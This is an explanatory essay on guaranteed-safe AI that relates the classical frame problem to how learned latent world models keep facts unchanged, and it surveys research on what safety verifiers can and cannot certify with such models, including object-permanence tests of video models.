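# What learned world models keep unchanged, and what a safety verifier can certify with them

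## Safety proofs, world models and the frame problem

Guaranteed-safe AI is a family of approaches that aim to give an AI system a quantitative guarantee that its behaviour is acceptable, under standards at least as strict as those that already apply to aircraft and medical devices. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gave the family its name and a common framework. The guarantee is about a mathematical model of the world, so it holds in the real world only to the extent that the model is accurate.

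People who wrote world models by hand soon ran into the frame problem, which is how to represent, and know, what an action leaves unchanged. When a neural network learns the model from data, nobody writes down what stays the same or directly chooses which features of the world the model represents. Judging whether a safety proof can still work with a learned model requires some older ideas from logic and an understanding of what the model consists of.

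### A proof relative to a model

A guaranteed-safe system needs a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model predicts how an agent's actions change the state of the world. The safety specification formally states which states or outcomes are acceptable. For a self-driving car, it might contain the rules of the road and a limit on physical harm to others. For a medical research system, it might limit how dangerous the system's molecules may be. The verifier checks, with a proof or a bound, that the AI's behaviour meets the specification relative to the world model. The guarantee does not depend on how engineers produced the AI, so the AI can stay a black box.

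The case for safety proofs starts from the limits of testing. A car that drives a million miles without a human taking over probably fails less than once in a million miles on the same kind of road. But Dalrymple and colleagues point out that this estimate may stop holding if other drivers start to behave more aggressively around such cars. A proof could cover situations that no test drive included, but it needs a world model to do so. Without one, a verifier can only relate inputs to outputs, such as a camera image to a steering command. Harm depends on what happens after the command, so the verifier needs a model of the car's surroundings to determine whether the car would hit a pedestrian.

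A proof that a robot never hits a shelf therefore applies only to the modelled robot and shelf. Dalrymple and colleagues show, for a simple case, that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a policy that is provably safe in the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a thousand, the guaranteed probability falls to about 37% after a thousand steps.

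The framework requires a world model detailed enough to express the specification, but not a complete one. The model should also cover all future effects that bear on the specification, erring on the side of caution where feasible. Engineers can write such a model by hand for an aircraft controller, but they may not be able to for surroundings that include people, economies or ecosystems. The alternative is to learn the model, though Dalrymple and colleagues rank a trained black-box simulator only one step above having no world model at all.

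### The frame problem

In 1969 John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes were trying to make a program reason in logic about the results of actions. In one example, they wanted to prove that a person could get into a telephone conversation by looking up a number in the phone book and dialing it. To do so, they had to add the assumption that someone who has a telephone still has it after consulting the book. With many actions and many facts, they would need such an assumption for almost every pair of action and fact. They called this the frame problem.

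*The Frame Problem*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives a smaller example that shows where the gap comes from. It has two rules. Painting an object gives it the new colour, and moving an object puts it in the new place. Suppose a red object in the house is painted blue and then moved to the garden. Classical logic can conclude from these rules that the object is in the garden, but not that it is blue, because neither rule excludes the possibility that moving an object changes its colour. Frame axioms close the gap by stating what an action does not change. Here, they would state that moving an object does not change its colour and that painting it does not change its position.

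Each frame axiom asserts persistence, the property that a fact or quantity keeps its value when nothing has changed it. A single axiom is trivial to write, but the number required is a problem. With 10 actions and 20 facts, there are 200 action-fact pairs. If each action changes 2 facts, 20 pairs involve a change, and each of the remaining 180 needs its own axiom saying that the action leaves the fact unchanged. With 100 actions and 1,000 facts, again at 2 changes per action, the number of axioms rises to 99,800.

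Philosophers later widened the frame problem into the question of how any reasoner could tell which of its beliefs an action bears on. The narrower, logical version matters first for a verifier, because a safety proof usually consists largely of claims that something bad has still not happened.

### Shorter lists, and what they assume

The obvious remedy is to write down only the changes and assume everything else stays the same. *STRIPS* (Fikes and Nilsson, 1971) describes a planning program that did this for a robot at the Stanford Research Institute. The program stored the current situation as a set of logical formulas, such as that the robot is at a, box B is at b, and box C is at c. Fikes and Nilsson called each such set a world model, though in the guaranteed-safe sense the world model would be the set together with the rules for changing it. Every action had a precondition, a delete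 list of formulas that might no longer be true afterwards, and an add list of formulas that became true.

Pushing a box from b to a, for instance, requires that the robot and the box both be at b. The delete list removes those two formulas, and the add list adds two that place the robot and the box at a. The formula about box C is on neither list, so the program keeps it unchanged. In the example with 10 actions and 20 facts, the 180 statements are no longer needed, and each of the 10 actions lists only its 2 changes.

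Raymond Reiter's successor-state axioms, from 1991, reach a similar economy inside logic itself, with one axiom for each fact instead of one description for each action. The designer starts by collecting every condition under which some action makes the fact true, and every condition under which some action makes it false. Write γ⁺ for the conditions that make fact F true and γ⁻ for those that make it false. Then, for any action a that is possible in situation s:

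F holds after a ⇔ γ⁺(a, s), or F holds in s and not γ⁻(a, s).

A vase is broken after an action if and only if either it is fragile and the action was dropping it, or it was already broken and the action did not repair it. For 20 facts there are 20 axioms of this kind, and the 180 persistence statements follow as theorems.

A list of effects supports the claim that dropping a fragile vase breaks it, but not the "only if" claim that nothing else does. Reiter's method adds that second claim, and the designer has to be right about it. STRIPS makes the same assumption less visibly, because a fact stays true there unless someone has put it on an action's delete list.

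Even in small settings, it is hard to list everything an action changes. Fikes and Nilsson noticed that when a robot moves, the program must also discard what it had stored about the direction the robot was facing, although the direction is not part of the command to move. Some facts also depend on others. If two boxes stand next to each other and the robot pushes one away, the program must delete the fact that they are next to each other. Fikes and Nilsson attached to each derived formula the basic formulas it depended on, so that deleting any of those also deleted the derived formula. This works for dependencies that somebody has recorded. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example in which nobody may have recorded the dependency. A robot takes a cup out of a cupboard with a spoon resting in it. If the program updates only the cup's location, it will have the wrong location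 for the spoon.

Changes can also happen without any listed action causing them. Brachman and Levesque (2005) note in their course slides on knowledge representation that the basic formalism is limited to known actions and excludes hidden outside events. It would not represent a cleaner opening a door, for example.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the technical frame problem is more or less solved, which seems fair if the problem is how to write axioms concisely. Researchers have also developed logics in which persistence is a default that new information can override, so a later discovery about wet paint need not invalidate the whole theory. None of these methods can detect that an effect is missing from the list.

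### A model that learns its own state

In a hand-written model, the facts have names. A learned latent world model is instead trained on recordings of camera images or other sensor readings, together with the actions an agent took.

The encoder is a learned function E that maps observations o to a latent state z = E(o), a vector of perhaps a few hundred numbers that represents the state of the world. Many encoders take past observations as well as the latest one, because a single image rarely shows everything that matters.

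The latent dynamics is a learned function f that predicts the next latent state from the current one and an action: ẑ′ = f(z, a). Feeding each prediction back into f gives a forecast several steps ahead without any new observation.

Engineers add a readout to turn these vectors into something a person cares about. The readout may be a classifier that outputs "door open" or "door shut", or a decoder that reconstructs an image or a distance. The safety specification then refers to the readout's output. Dalrymple and colleagues allow for this in their framework, where a specification in formal logic may use neural components for concepts that are hard to define by hand.

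Training adjusts E and f so that predictions match the recordings. One common measure of the mismatch is the model error, which is the distance between the predicted latent state, f(E(o), a), and the encoding of the actual next observation, E(o′).

Such a model contains no frame axioms or delete lists. If the door stays open while the robot crosses the room, that is because f happens to map one latent state that the readout decodes as "open" to another that it also decodes as "open". Persistence is therefore a numerical property of the trained function rather than a stated assumption.

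### The robot, the door and the alarm

A building has a hall, a storeroom and one door between them. A robot can open the door, shut it, or cross to the other room if the door is open. The relevant facts are which room the robot is in, whether the door is open and whether an alarm is ringing. The 3 actions and 3 facts form 9 action-fact pairs. In the real building, opening the door also sets off the alarm. So 4 pairs are effects (opening changes the door and the alarm, shutting changes the door, crossing changes the room), and the other 5 are cases of persistence, where the action leaves the fact unchanged. The owner wants a proof that the alarm never rings.

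A model may lack a variable that the specification needs. Suppose it describes only the room and the door. None of its four possible states includes whether the alarm is ringing, so the owner's specification cannot be written in the model's terms. A verifier can still prove other properties, for example that the robot never tries to cross while the door is shut. Those proofs may be valid, but they have no bearing on the alarm. In a hand-written model, this failure is easy to notice if somebody thinks of the alarm and tries to state a requirement about it. If nobody does, the verifier can complete its proof and the alarm can still ring.

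**Missing effect.** Now the designer adds the alarm as a variable but does not know about the contact on the door. No listed action makes the alarm ring, so its successor-state axiom reduces to the condition that the alarm rings after an action if and only if it was ringing before. The specification can now be written, and the verifier proves it by induction. The alarm is quiet at the start, and if it is quiet before an action, it is quiet afterward, so it stays quiet throughout every plan of any length. The proof is valid, but the alarm rings the first time the robot opens the door, so the verifier has proved a false persistence.

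This seems worse than having no variable, because the owner receives a certificate for exactly the property that fails. Concise notation also makes the error harder to notice. With explicit frame axioms, someone would have had to write "opening the door leaves the alarm quiet", and an electrician reading the list might have objected. In STRIPS, the error is a missing entry in the add list for opening the door. Reiter's form is somewhat easier to audit, since everything that can start the alarm is in one axiom, and an alarm that nothing can start looks odd.

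**Merged states.** Learning can introduce a failure even when no list contains a mistake. Suppose the building's alarm now has a switch, and opening the door sets off the alarm only when the switch is on. A small light on a panel shows the setting. Engineers record 1,000 door openings, 950 with the switch off and 50 with it on, and train a latent world model on the recordings. The light covers a few pixels and the encoder does not preserve it, so the real states with the switch on and off have the same latent state. The set of real states that an encoder maps to one latent state is called a fiber. This fiber contains both a state where opening the door is harmless and one where it sets off the alarm.

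The latent dynamics model makes the same prediction whether the switch is on or off. If it outputs probabilities, its best fit to the recordings is a 5% chance that the alarm rings. If it outputs only the most likely result, it predicts that the alarm will stay quiet. If the specification tolerates a 10% risk, the verifier approves opening the door. Then the owner puts the robot on the night shift, when the switch is always on, and the alarm rings every time the robot opens the door.

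More training on the same recordings would not help, and neither would a better f. In the missing-effect case, the designer could repair the model by adding one line about the door. Here, the information that distinguishes the two situations is lost before the dynamics are applied, so the repair has to change the encoder or the observations it receives.

Any useful model ignores most of the world, and it can leave out the colour of the storeroom walls without loss. Merging can cause problems when states in one fiber differ in ways that bear on the specification, now or after some sequence of actions. A cautious model could keep the merged state and record that the alarm may be either quiet or ringing after the door opens. This would be a sound abstraction, a simplified model that includes every behaviour the real system can show, so that safety proved in it carries over. The verifier would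 then refuse to certify the plan at any hour, although refusal is only correct at night. Ordinary training for accurate prediction does not by itself produce sound abstractions.

Merging also makes a missing variable harder to notice. In a hand-written model, the owner can look for an alarm term and see that there is none. In a learned model, an engineer can always train a classifier on the latent state and label it "alarm", and it will output an answer even if the latent state contains no information about the alarm. Suppose the encoder discards all information about the alarm, and the alarm is quiet in 990 of 1,000 test recordings. A classifier that always outputs "quiet" is 99% accurate. The specification "the alarm classifier never outputs 'ringing'" is then well formed, and the verifier can prove it for every plan the robot could follow.

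## How neural networks store what does not change

Training and the update rule engineers build into the latent dynamics f both affect how reliably a learned model predicts that the door stays open while the robot crosses the room. Some update rules keep a value unless the network computes a change to it. Others rebuild the whole state at every step, so the network has to learn to copy the values that should stay the same.

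Only some latent states need to hold facts for long. Kim (2026), in *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints*, sorts world models by six roles their latent state can serve: predictive embedding, recurrent belief state, object and causal structure, latent action interface, planning interface and memory. Persistence matters most for belief states, objects and memory. A belief state summarises what past observations imply about things now out of view, an object-structured state must track which object is which, and a memory must preserve a place or a fact until the agent needs it again. A model can predict the next few frames well and still fail at all three. Kim also argues that architecture does not determine the role, so a network that can hold a fact may not hold the one a safety specification needs.

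### Adding a change to the old state

The simplest way to favour persistence is to have the network predict only the change:

z′ = z + Δ(z, a).

If a network predicts the next state as z′ = z + Δ, the state stays the same when Δ is zero. A network that predicts z′ directly would have to reproduce several hundred numbers to get the same result. *AD-WM* (2026), a world model for robot planning, uses the additive form because successive images share much of their content. It is trained to match Δ to the difference between the encodings of two successive observations.

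Predicting the change in state, rather than the whole next state, makes persistence easier to learn but gives the network no new ability. If the network is flexible enough, both approaches have the same best solution. Predicting the change also does not ensure that the prediction reflects the action, so *AD-WM* adds training terms that favour predictions from which another network can recover the action.

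The stored value drifts because Δ, the change added at each step, is almost never exactly zero. Suppose the door's openness reads 1 and each step of the forecast adds −0.001. After 500 steps it reads 0.5, halfway to shut. If the errors had random signs, they would mostly cancel, and the typical drift would be about 0.02. The one-step error is the same size in both cases, so it can't be used to tell them apart.

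Even a well-fitted predictor can make large errors when forecasting many steps ahead. *One-Step Next-Latent Prediction Is Not a World Model* (2026) gives an example in which each value is a fraction of the previous one plus random noise. The squared error of the forecast grows from 0.998 at the first step to 5.10 at the sixteenth because of noise in the process, not a bad fit. Outside linear models with Gaussian noise, a low one-step loss does not determine what the long forecast will be.

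### Gates that are nearly shut

Gated recurrent networks, such as the GRU (gated recurrent unit), multiply the change by a gate. For each coordinate h of the state, the network computes a candidate value c and a gate u between 0 and 1:

h′ = (1 − u) · h + u · c.

This is the additive update again, with u · (c − h) as the change. The network keeps the old value h when the gate u is near 0 and replaces it with c when u is near 1. Since the network computes u from the current input and state, u can rise when the robot operates the door and stay near 0 otherwise.

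The gate is a sigmoid, u = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), which approaches 0 as its input s falls but never reaches it, so some of the old value is lost at every step. If u stays constant, the share that remains after n steps is (1 − u)ⁿ. With u = 0.001, about 37% remains after 1,000 steps. Keeping 99% over the same period requires a u of about 0.00001, so s has to fall from about −6.9 to −11.5.

The harm from the leak depends on the candidate. If c equals the stored value, the value does not change. The worst case is a candidate that contradicts the stored value. Suppose +1 stands for an open door and −1 for a shut one, and the candidate is −1 throughout the robot's crossing. With u = 0.001, the stored value falls below zero after 693 steps. The readout then switches from "open" to "shut", although no single step moved the value by more than 0.002.

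### Gates that shut completely

*Sparsely Changing Latent States for Prediction and Planning in Partially Observable Domains* (Gumbsch, Butz and Martius, 2021) introduces GateL0RD, a recurrent network designed to remove this leak. It updates its state as a GRU does, but its gate, max(0, tanh s), is exactly zero whenever the gate's input s is zero or less. When the gate for a coordinate of the state is zero, that coordinate keeps exactly the same value.

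Training also adds a penalty for every coordinate that changes at each step, so an update lowers the total loss only if it improves the predictions enough to offset the penalty. A count of changes has no useful gradient, so Gumbsch and colleagues use the gradient of a straight line instead. They also add noise to the gate's input during training and remove it for testing.

In one test, the network received the first two positions of a billiard ball and predicted the next 50. Its latent state changed mainly around collisions, when the ball's velocity changes. With a fairly strong penalty, only two coordinates changed per sequence on average. In a harder task, a sheep walked behind a wall, and the agent had to place a cage where it would reappear. To do this, the agent had to remember the sheep's horizontal position for more than 30 steps. GateL0RD was the only one of four types of recurrent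 network to succeed more than half the time on average.

An exact zero is useful to a verifier. If the verifier can prove that a coordinate's s is at most zero for every state and input in a region, that coordinate cannot change for as long as the forecast stays in the region.

The corresponding risk is that the gate stays shut when the real fact changes. If the alarm rarely rings in the recordings, the penalty favours a model in which the alarm's coordinate never changes. Gumbsch and colleagues found that too strong a penalty made predictions worse, and that the method is counterproductive when the hidden state changes continuously. This would apply to a slowly draining battery.

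### Slots that follow objects

Object-centric models divide the latent state into slots, vectors that each represent one object, such as a door or a box. Persistence then includes identity, because the slot that represented a box a minute ago should still represent the same box. In slot attention, the common design, slots compete to explain parts of an image, and nothing fixes their order from one image to the next. The planning system in *Causal Object-Centric Models for Planning with Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) therefore initialises each frame's slots with those from the frame before.

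Hidden objects remain difficult to track. *TSA* (Nguyen, Tran and colleagues, 2026) describes a video in which a capsized kayak completely hides a kayaker. The standard update forces every slot to match something visible, so the kayaker's slot takes on features of the kayak's hull. When the kayaker reappears, a different slot represents them.

Their remedy is a learned gate for each slot, with the same formula as in a GRU. When the object is out of view, the gate should keep the slot near its previous value and stop it from influencing the model's reconstruction of the frame. Nguyen and colleagues tested these two uses separately and together on long, crowded videos, with HOTA, a tracking score with a maximum of 100. Gating the reconstruction alone raised the score only from 7.4 to 7.9. Gating the update alone raised it to 21.2, and doing both raised it to 39.4. These figures come from single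 training runs, but the differences are large, so overwriting hidden slots seems to be the main problem.

The gate is still a sigmoid, so a hidden slot is only approximately frozen. Freezing is also the wrong default for an object that keeps moving while out of view, as the sheep did. *iSEE* (2026) estimates where hidden objects are and returns them to their slots after long occlusions, but its slots sometimes attach to a similar-looking object instead. This could badly mislead a verifier, because the slot's values may be stable while describing the wrong object, and a proof that the box in slot 3 has not moved would then be about a different box.

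### Looking the fact up again

A transformer can look up a past fact instead of carrying it forward from step to step. For each past input it stores two vectors, a key and a value. At each new step it compares a query with all the keys, and a function called softmax turns the resulting scores into weights that add up to 1. The output is the weighted average of the stored values. If the model observed an open door at step 3, the same record is still there at step 3,000 if it has not been deleted. Repeated updates do not change the record, so each lookup gives the same result and the door stays open in the forecast.

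Video world models, which generate frames in response to a user's actions, can remember places in this way. *WorldKV* (2026) reports that one such model, trained with a window of only six frames, could use much older keys and values as long-term visual memory. Its method stores old keys and values and retrieves the relevant ones when the user returns to a scene. Without such storage, they are lost once they leave the window, and *Addressable Memory for Video World Models* (2026) notes that the usual windows are not sized for arbitrarily long runs.

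A stored record can also lose its influence as the number of records grows. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) proves that, if the scores stay within fixed bounds, the weight softmax gives each record shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of records. Suppose the record of the door scores 5 points above every other record. It receives 60% of the weight among 100 records, but only 1.5% among 10,000. To keep 60%, it would need a lead of about 9.6 points. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) shows that the required lead grows with the logarithm of n, and that a different function, α-entmax, avoids the problem by giving irrelevant records a weight of exactly zero.

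That proof describes the limit, but in practice the content of the other records may matter more than their number. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) describes a lookup task with contexts of 512 to 32,000 tokens, where the same positions were filled with either neutral text or statements in the same format as the evidence. At equal length, the loss varied with the competing statements and with how much attention the evidence kept.

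Facts that change create this kind of competition. After the robot has opened and shut the door 20 times, the store holds many similar but conflicting records, and only the latest is right. Kim lists stale retrieval among the ways memory fails. Even the latest record may be out of date if a later event changed the door out of view. A model that looks facts up therefore still has the frame problem, but the problem arises when it reads a fact rather than when it updates the state.

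### Bits with add and delete effects

The last mechanism brings back the add and delete lists of STRIPS, except that a network learns them. Asai, Kajino and colleagues (2021), in *Classical Planning in Deep Latent Space*, built a system called Latplan that learns from pairs of images taken before and after an action, with no labels for the facts or the actions. An encoder turns each image into a string of bits, for example 200 of them, and another network sorts the image pairs into numbered actions. The prediction for each bit is

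z′ = step(m(z) + k),

where m is an increasing function, k is a number that depends only on the action and the bit, and step outputs 1 for a positive input and 0 for a negative one. A large positive k turns the bit on whatever it was before, a large negative k turns it off, and a k near zero leaves it alone. No value of k can turn 0 into 1 and also 1 into 0, because m preserves their order. So each action either adds a bit, deletes it or leaves it unchanged. Asai and colleagues prove this for the ideal case in which the predicted bits always match the encoded ones.

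To extract the lists of effects, Latplan applies each action to a string of all zeros and a string of all ones. The bits that turn on in the first string are the add effects, and the bits that turn off in the second are the delete effects. Latplan writes the result in PDDL, a standard language for planning problems, so that ordinary planning software can use it. With such a file, an existing planner found an optimal 14-step solution to a sliding-tile puzzle that the system had learned only from images.

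An unchanged bit cannot fade because the step function restores it to exactly 0 or 1 each time. The encoder is the weak point. Asai and colleagues found that some bits flipped at random between identical or nearly identical images. They reduced the problem by removing randomness from the encoder after training and by penalising bits that are 1 without enough support from the image. They acknowledge that real training does not reach the ideal case, so the plans are not guaranteed to be correct.

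The more recent *STRIPS-WM* (Ajith and Chamzas, 2026) makes persistence an explicit constraint. A solver chooses the bits and the effects together, and a bit must keep its value if the action neither adds nor deletes it. The solver can break this rule for a penalty, in case the data are noisy. In a simulated table-setting task with 101 states, it found a model that reproduced every recorded transition without breaking the rule. Some of the longer plans from that model still failed when the researchers checked them against the true transitions. In a separate robot simulation, objects sometimes ended up between the permitted positions, an outcome that none of the 101 states described and from which the system could not recover.

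Learned effects can also include uncertainty about whether a fact persists. *Neurosymbolic Action Model Learning under Partial Observability* (Kikaj, De Smet and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that learns from image sequences in which some facts are out of view. For each pair of action and fact, the model assigns probabilities to four roles, one of which is that the action does not involve the fact. This is close to a probabilistic frame axiom. If an image does not show whether the gripper holds a block, other images and the known final state can still help determine whether it does.

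### Testing a decoded quantity

A coordinate of the latent state can change while the fact it encodes stays the same, so checking whether the coordinate stays constant is not a reliable test of persistence. For example, Latplan's unstable bits flip without altering the reconstructed image, and two slots can swap objects without anything moving in the room.

A quantity can change even when every coordinate that represents it looks stable. Suppose a model represents the door's openness as the sum of 100 coordinates. If each moves by 0.001 in the same direction, the openness changes by 0.1. The openness can also stay the same while individual coordinates look unstable, for example when one rises by 0.3 and another falls by 0.3. Even when GateL0RD keeps its state exactly constant, its output can change, because the output also depends on the current input.

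The test should therefore use a quantity q(z), such as how far the door is open or the distance to a shelf, that a readout decodes from the whole latent state.

A decoder may be accurate near real observations and fail many steps into a forecast. *Rollout-Decoded Reconstruction for Long-Horizon Prediction in Latent World Models* (2026) points out that standard training does not tie a decoder's quality to the latent states that a long forecast reaches. It proposes decoding the model's own forecasts during training and penalising the errors. A readout that ignores its input, such as an alarm classifier that always outputs "quiet", is worse, because its output never changes and so it passes any persistence test.

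### What a verifier would have to prove

For an action a that should leave q alone, the verifier has to show that

|q(f(z, a)) − q(z)| ≤ e for every latent state z in a region R.

The claim covers every state in R, so checking a million sampled states would not be enough. The verifier also has to show that the forecast stays inside R, because the bound does not apply to states outside R.

If both hold, q can move by at most e per step and n × e over n steps. With e = 0.01 and 500 steps, the permitted drift is 5. If q is a distance in metres, that is probably more than the width of the storeroom. If q is the door's openness on a scale from 0 to 1, the bound stops being informative much earlier, since a door that starts fully open could read 0.5 after 50 steps. To limit the drift to 0.5 over 500 steps, e would have to be 0.001.

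The real drift may be much smaller, since errors in opposite directions cancel, but a verifier cannot rely on that cancellation. Nguyen and colleagues use the same kind of sum to bound the drift of a hidden slot. They argue that the slot's successive changes tend to point the same way, because each update starts from a state that has already drifted, so the worst case is plausible.

Some designs stop the bound from growing. A gate that is provably shut makes the change in its coordinate exactly zero. Rounding the openness to 0 or 1 after every step also helps, because an error of 0.01 disappears before it can add to the next one. Rounding suits facts with a few possible values. For a continuous quantity, such as the position of a box, it loses precision and can erase real but slow movements.

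With a symbolic frame axiom, the error does not grow in this way. "Crossing the room leaves the door as it was" amounts to e = 0, so a proof by induction covers plans of any length. The axiom can still be false about the building, as it was when the designer did not know that opening the door set off the alarm. A numerical bound can also be false about the building, because it describes only f. A network that never learned about the alarm contact could satisfy the bound for opening the door with a small e, even though opening the door sets off the alarm.

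An advantage of a learned model is that f should predict the alarm ringing when the door opens, provided the recordings show this and the latent state represents the alarm. An attempt to prove that the alarm stays silent would then correctly fail. Somebody still has to decide which persistence claims to check, but the list can be much shorter than a full set of frame axioms because it needs to cover only the quantities in the specification and whatever they depend on.

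## Do trained models keep track of what they cannot see?

A network with the right gates or a long enough memory can hold a fact about something out of view. Experiments are needed to tell whether trained models do so. Models can fail in two opposite ways, forgetting and freezing. A model forgets when it drops a fact that still holds. For example, a robot leaves the storeroom door open and turns away so that its camera no longer shows the door, and the forecast soon contains no open door. A model freezes when it keeps a value that should have changed, as when a spring slowly pulls the unseen door shut but the forecast still shows it wide open a minute later.

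A safety proof can be wrong if the model drops hidden objects from its predictions or wrongly assumes they stay still. If the model drops a person behind a shelf, the verifier may approve a path through that person. The same can happen if the model keeps the person in place after they have walked elsewhere. A test for the first error can reward the second, because a model that keeps copying its last view forward never drops anything. The most useful experiments therefore include some things that should stay the same and others that should change.

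### Looking for a hidden ball in a model's predictions

Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, tested V-JEPA 2, a video model from Meta. It learns by predicting the latent features of hidden parts of a clip from the visible parts. It has an encoder and a predictor, and the researchers left both unchanged during the test. Their method, which they call a belief probe, has five steps:

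1. Render two versions of a short clip in which a ball rolls along a row. The versions are identical up to a chosen frame. After that the ball keeps rolling in one and is gone in the other, and they differ only in the strip along the ball's path.
2. Encode the clip without that strip from the chosen frame on, so that nothing in the input shows which version is the real one.
3. Let the predictor fill in the latent features of the missing strip.
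4. Encode both complete versions, to get the features the strip would have with the ball and without it.
5. Check which of the two is closer to the prediction at the ball's expected position. Repeat this for 60 scenes and for every 0.27 seconds of video.

The score is the share of scenes in which the prediction is closer to the version with the ball. A model with no memory would not necessarily score 0.5, since a predictor that fills the strip with plain background is always closer to the version without the ball. Xie and Alanwar therefore ran controls. In one, they never drew a ball. In another, the ball left the frame when the hiding began, which exposes a model that encodes the presence of a ball in the scene but not its location. They also scored a copy of the last visible features as if it were a prediction.

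For ViT-H, the middle of three model sizes, the share was 0.92 just after the ball disappeared and 0.00 after 0.27 seconds. In the control without a ball, it was 0.30 and 0.00 at the same two times. The largest model's share fell from 0.98 to 0.17 over the same interval, so using a larger model did not solve the problem.

A stationary ball should be easier, because the predictor only has to leave it where it was. From about half a second on, ViT-H's prediction was closer to the version with the ball than to the version without it in an average of 41% of scenes, compared with 97–98% for the copy of the last view.

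The encoder's features still contained the information, and a linear classifier detected the ball in them with 100% accuracy. After a box had closed over the ball and moved away, the box's features still revealed its contents with 91–100% accuracy for 3.5 seconds. The encoder processes all the visible frames together, including those from before the box closed, so this result is not evidence of a memory that lasts from one window of video to the next. When Xie and Alanwar applied the encoder's classifier to the predictor's output, it found the ball in 2% of scenes half a second after the box closed and in none later.

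The predictor's output still carried some information about the hidden ball. Half a second after a moving ball disappeared, the prediction lay 43% of the way from the version without the ball to the version with it, against 14% for the control. A new classifier, trained on the predictor's output, could tell scenes with a hidden ball from control scenes almost perfectly. This complicates verification because whether the latent state "contains" the ball depends on which classifier reads it. Under a specification that used the encoder's classifier, the strip would count as empty.

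The predictor seems to fill gaps from what surrounds them at the same instant and to make little use of the past, though Xie and Alanwar treat this explanation as a hypothesis. When the researchers showed the ball again in the last four frames, only the hidden interval right next to those frames changed, from 0.00 to 0.15. When they also hid 90% of the surrounding context, as in the model's original training, ViT-H kept the ball for 1.1 seconds, while the other two model sizes still lost it within 0.3 seconds.

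### How training moves a model from forgetting to freezing

A short period of training fixed the forgetting, at least in rendered scenes. Xie and Alanwar trained the predictor alone for 3,000 steps on clips in which a ball enters a box that later opens. Before this training, when a moving box opened after half a second, the prediction was closer to the version with the ball in 5% of scenes. Afterwards the figure was 100% at every delay up to 2.9 seconds, and both controls stayed at zero. The training clips came from the same renderer as the test, so a perfect score is not surprising. With natural video as the background, the score was 85–97%.

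The retrained predictor may have learned something closer to a fixed expectation than to tracking. Even when the last frames showed that the ball's path was empty, it placed the ball in the hidden interval in 65–100% of scenes for the first 1.6 seconds.

A test with real hands shows the problem more clearly. The researchers took videos of hands that close and reopen, and digitally placed a coin on some of the open palms. They trained a predictor only on clips with a coin in the hand and clips in which no coin ever appeared. The predictor expected a coin in 75% of the held-out events where the coin was still there, and in all three events where someone had taken the coin away before the hand closed. It had learned that a hand that once held a coin will reveal a coin. This error amounts to a missing entry on a delete list.

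The model gave the right answer in every held-out event from that dataset when the encoder was also trained and the training data included clips with a removed coin and rendered container clips. Without the container clips, it still expected a coin in one of the three events where someone had removed it. There were only eight held-out events, so the results are better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size.

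How training hides parts of the video also matters. V-JEPA 2 was originally trained with tube masks, which hide the same region in every frame. Xie and Alanwar continued training the smallest model either with tube masks or with a mixture that included a few container clips and masks that hide a region only from some frame onward. They then compared each prediction for a moving ball with three possibilities: the ball kept moving, stopped where it was last visible, or vanished.

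| Further training | Moving ball kept at 0.8 s | Stationary ball kept at 1.07 s | Moving ball at 0.8 s: moving / stopped / gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 12% | 0 / 3 / 97% |
| Tube masks, handling of objects, run 1 | 90% | 28% | 45 / 37 / 18% |
| Tube masks, handling of objects, run 2 | 82% | 37% | 27 / 57 / 17% |
| Tube masks, internet-style video | 90% | 15% | 72 / 17 / 12% |
| Mixture of masks | 32% | 100% | 10 / 82 / 8% |

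With tube masks, the model often carried a moving ball forward but usually lost a stationary one. With the mixture, it always kept the stationary ball but mostly froze the moving one. All but one of these runs were done only once, and the training recipes differ from the original in several ways, so the masks may not be the only cause. Still, the choice of masks seems to partly determine what the model assumes stays unchanged, as frame axioms do in a hand-written model, except that nobody writes these assumptions down.

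### Why a physics benchmark does not settle the question

IntPhys-2019, a common test of intuitive physics, pairs a possible video with an impossible one, such as a clip in which an object vanishes behind a screen. The model passes if its prediction error is higher for the impossible video. The 3,000 steps of container training raised ViT-H's score from 84.2% to 93.3%, possibly because the model became better at tracking hidden objects.

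Xie and Alanwar checked this by training on the same kind of rendered scenes without the container exercise. The resulting model scored slightly higher, at 94.3%, although it kept a ball in a closed box in at most 30% of scenes. Training on scenes where nothing moved gave 93.8%. Training on scenes where objects jumped to random positions in every frame still gave 88.7%, so roughly half of the gain came from adapting to this style of image.

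The benchmark also ranked the models differently from the probe. The model trained on motionless scenes scored about as well on IntPhys as the one trained on moving scenes. But after about a second, the first model kept track of a hidden moving ball in only 18% of scenes, compared with 88% for the second. Changing the rule for combining prediction errors also changed the benchmark's ranking. The models that handled the coins correctly scored 27% and 31%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

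IntPhys reduces each video to a measure of surprise, and many things besides a lost object affect it. For instance, a model trained only on clips in which objects jump may assign less surprise to an impossible jump. A high score is therefore poor evidence for any particular claim about object persistence.

The belief probe is closer to what a verifier needs because it examines the predicted latent state itself, at each moment and against controls. It can refute the claim that a fact persists in the latent dynamics, but it cannot certify that claim, because 60 rendered scenes do not establish a bound for every state in a region. Xie and Alanwar also did not test the version of V-JEPA 2 that a planner would use, which takes a robot's actions as input.

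### Objects that move with their containers

Objects carried inside a container, like the spoon that travels with its cup, were hard for hand-written models and remain hard for video models. Xie and Alanwar also tested Cosmos-Predict1-4B, an Nvidia model that predicts video one token at a time. They measured whether, when a box opened, the model gave a higher probability to a ball appearing if the ball had been hidden inside than if it had left the frame. It did so in 97% of scenes when the ball had spent about a second in a stationary box, but in only 53%, about chance, when the box had moved. Against a weaker control, a box that had never held a ball, the figure for the moving box was 90%. The stricter control showed that the model expected a ball somewhere in the scene but did not connect it with the moving box.

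*Training Object Permanence in World Models* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found similar errors in newer video generators. The study used 150 kinds of 3D animation about hidden and solid objects. Each of 14 models continued clips from their first half and a text description, and people compared the results in pairs. In one task, a ball sits under the front cup of a turntable that then makes half a turn. Seedance 2.5, one of the better-rated models, turned the table correctly but lifted the cup that was now at the front. In effect, it kept the ball in the same place in the room when it should have kept it under the same cup. In another task, Gemini Omni Flash 1.1 generated a video in which three balls entered a tunnel and four came out.

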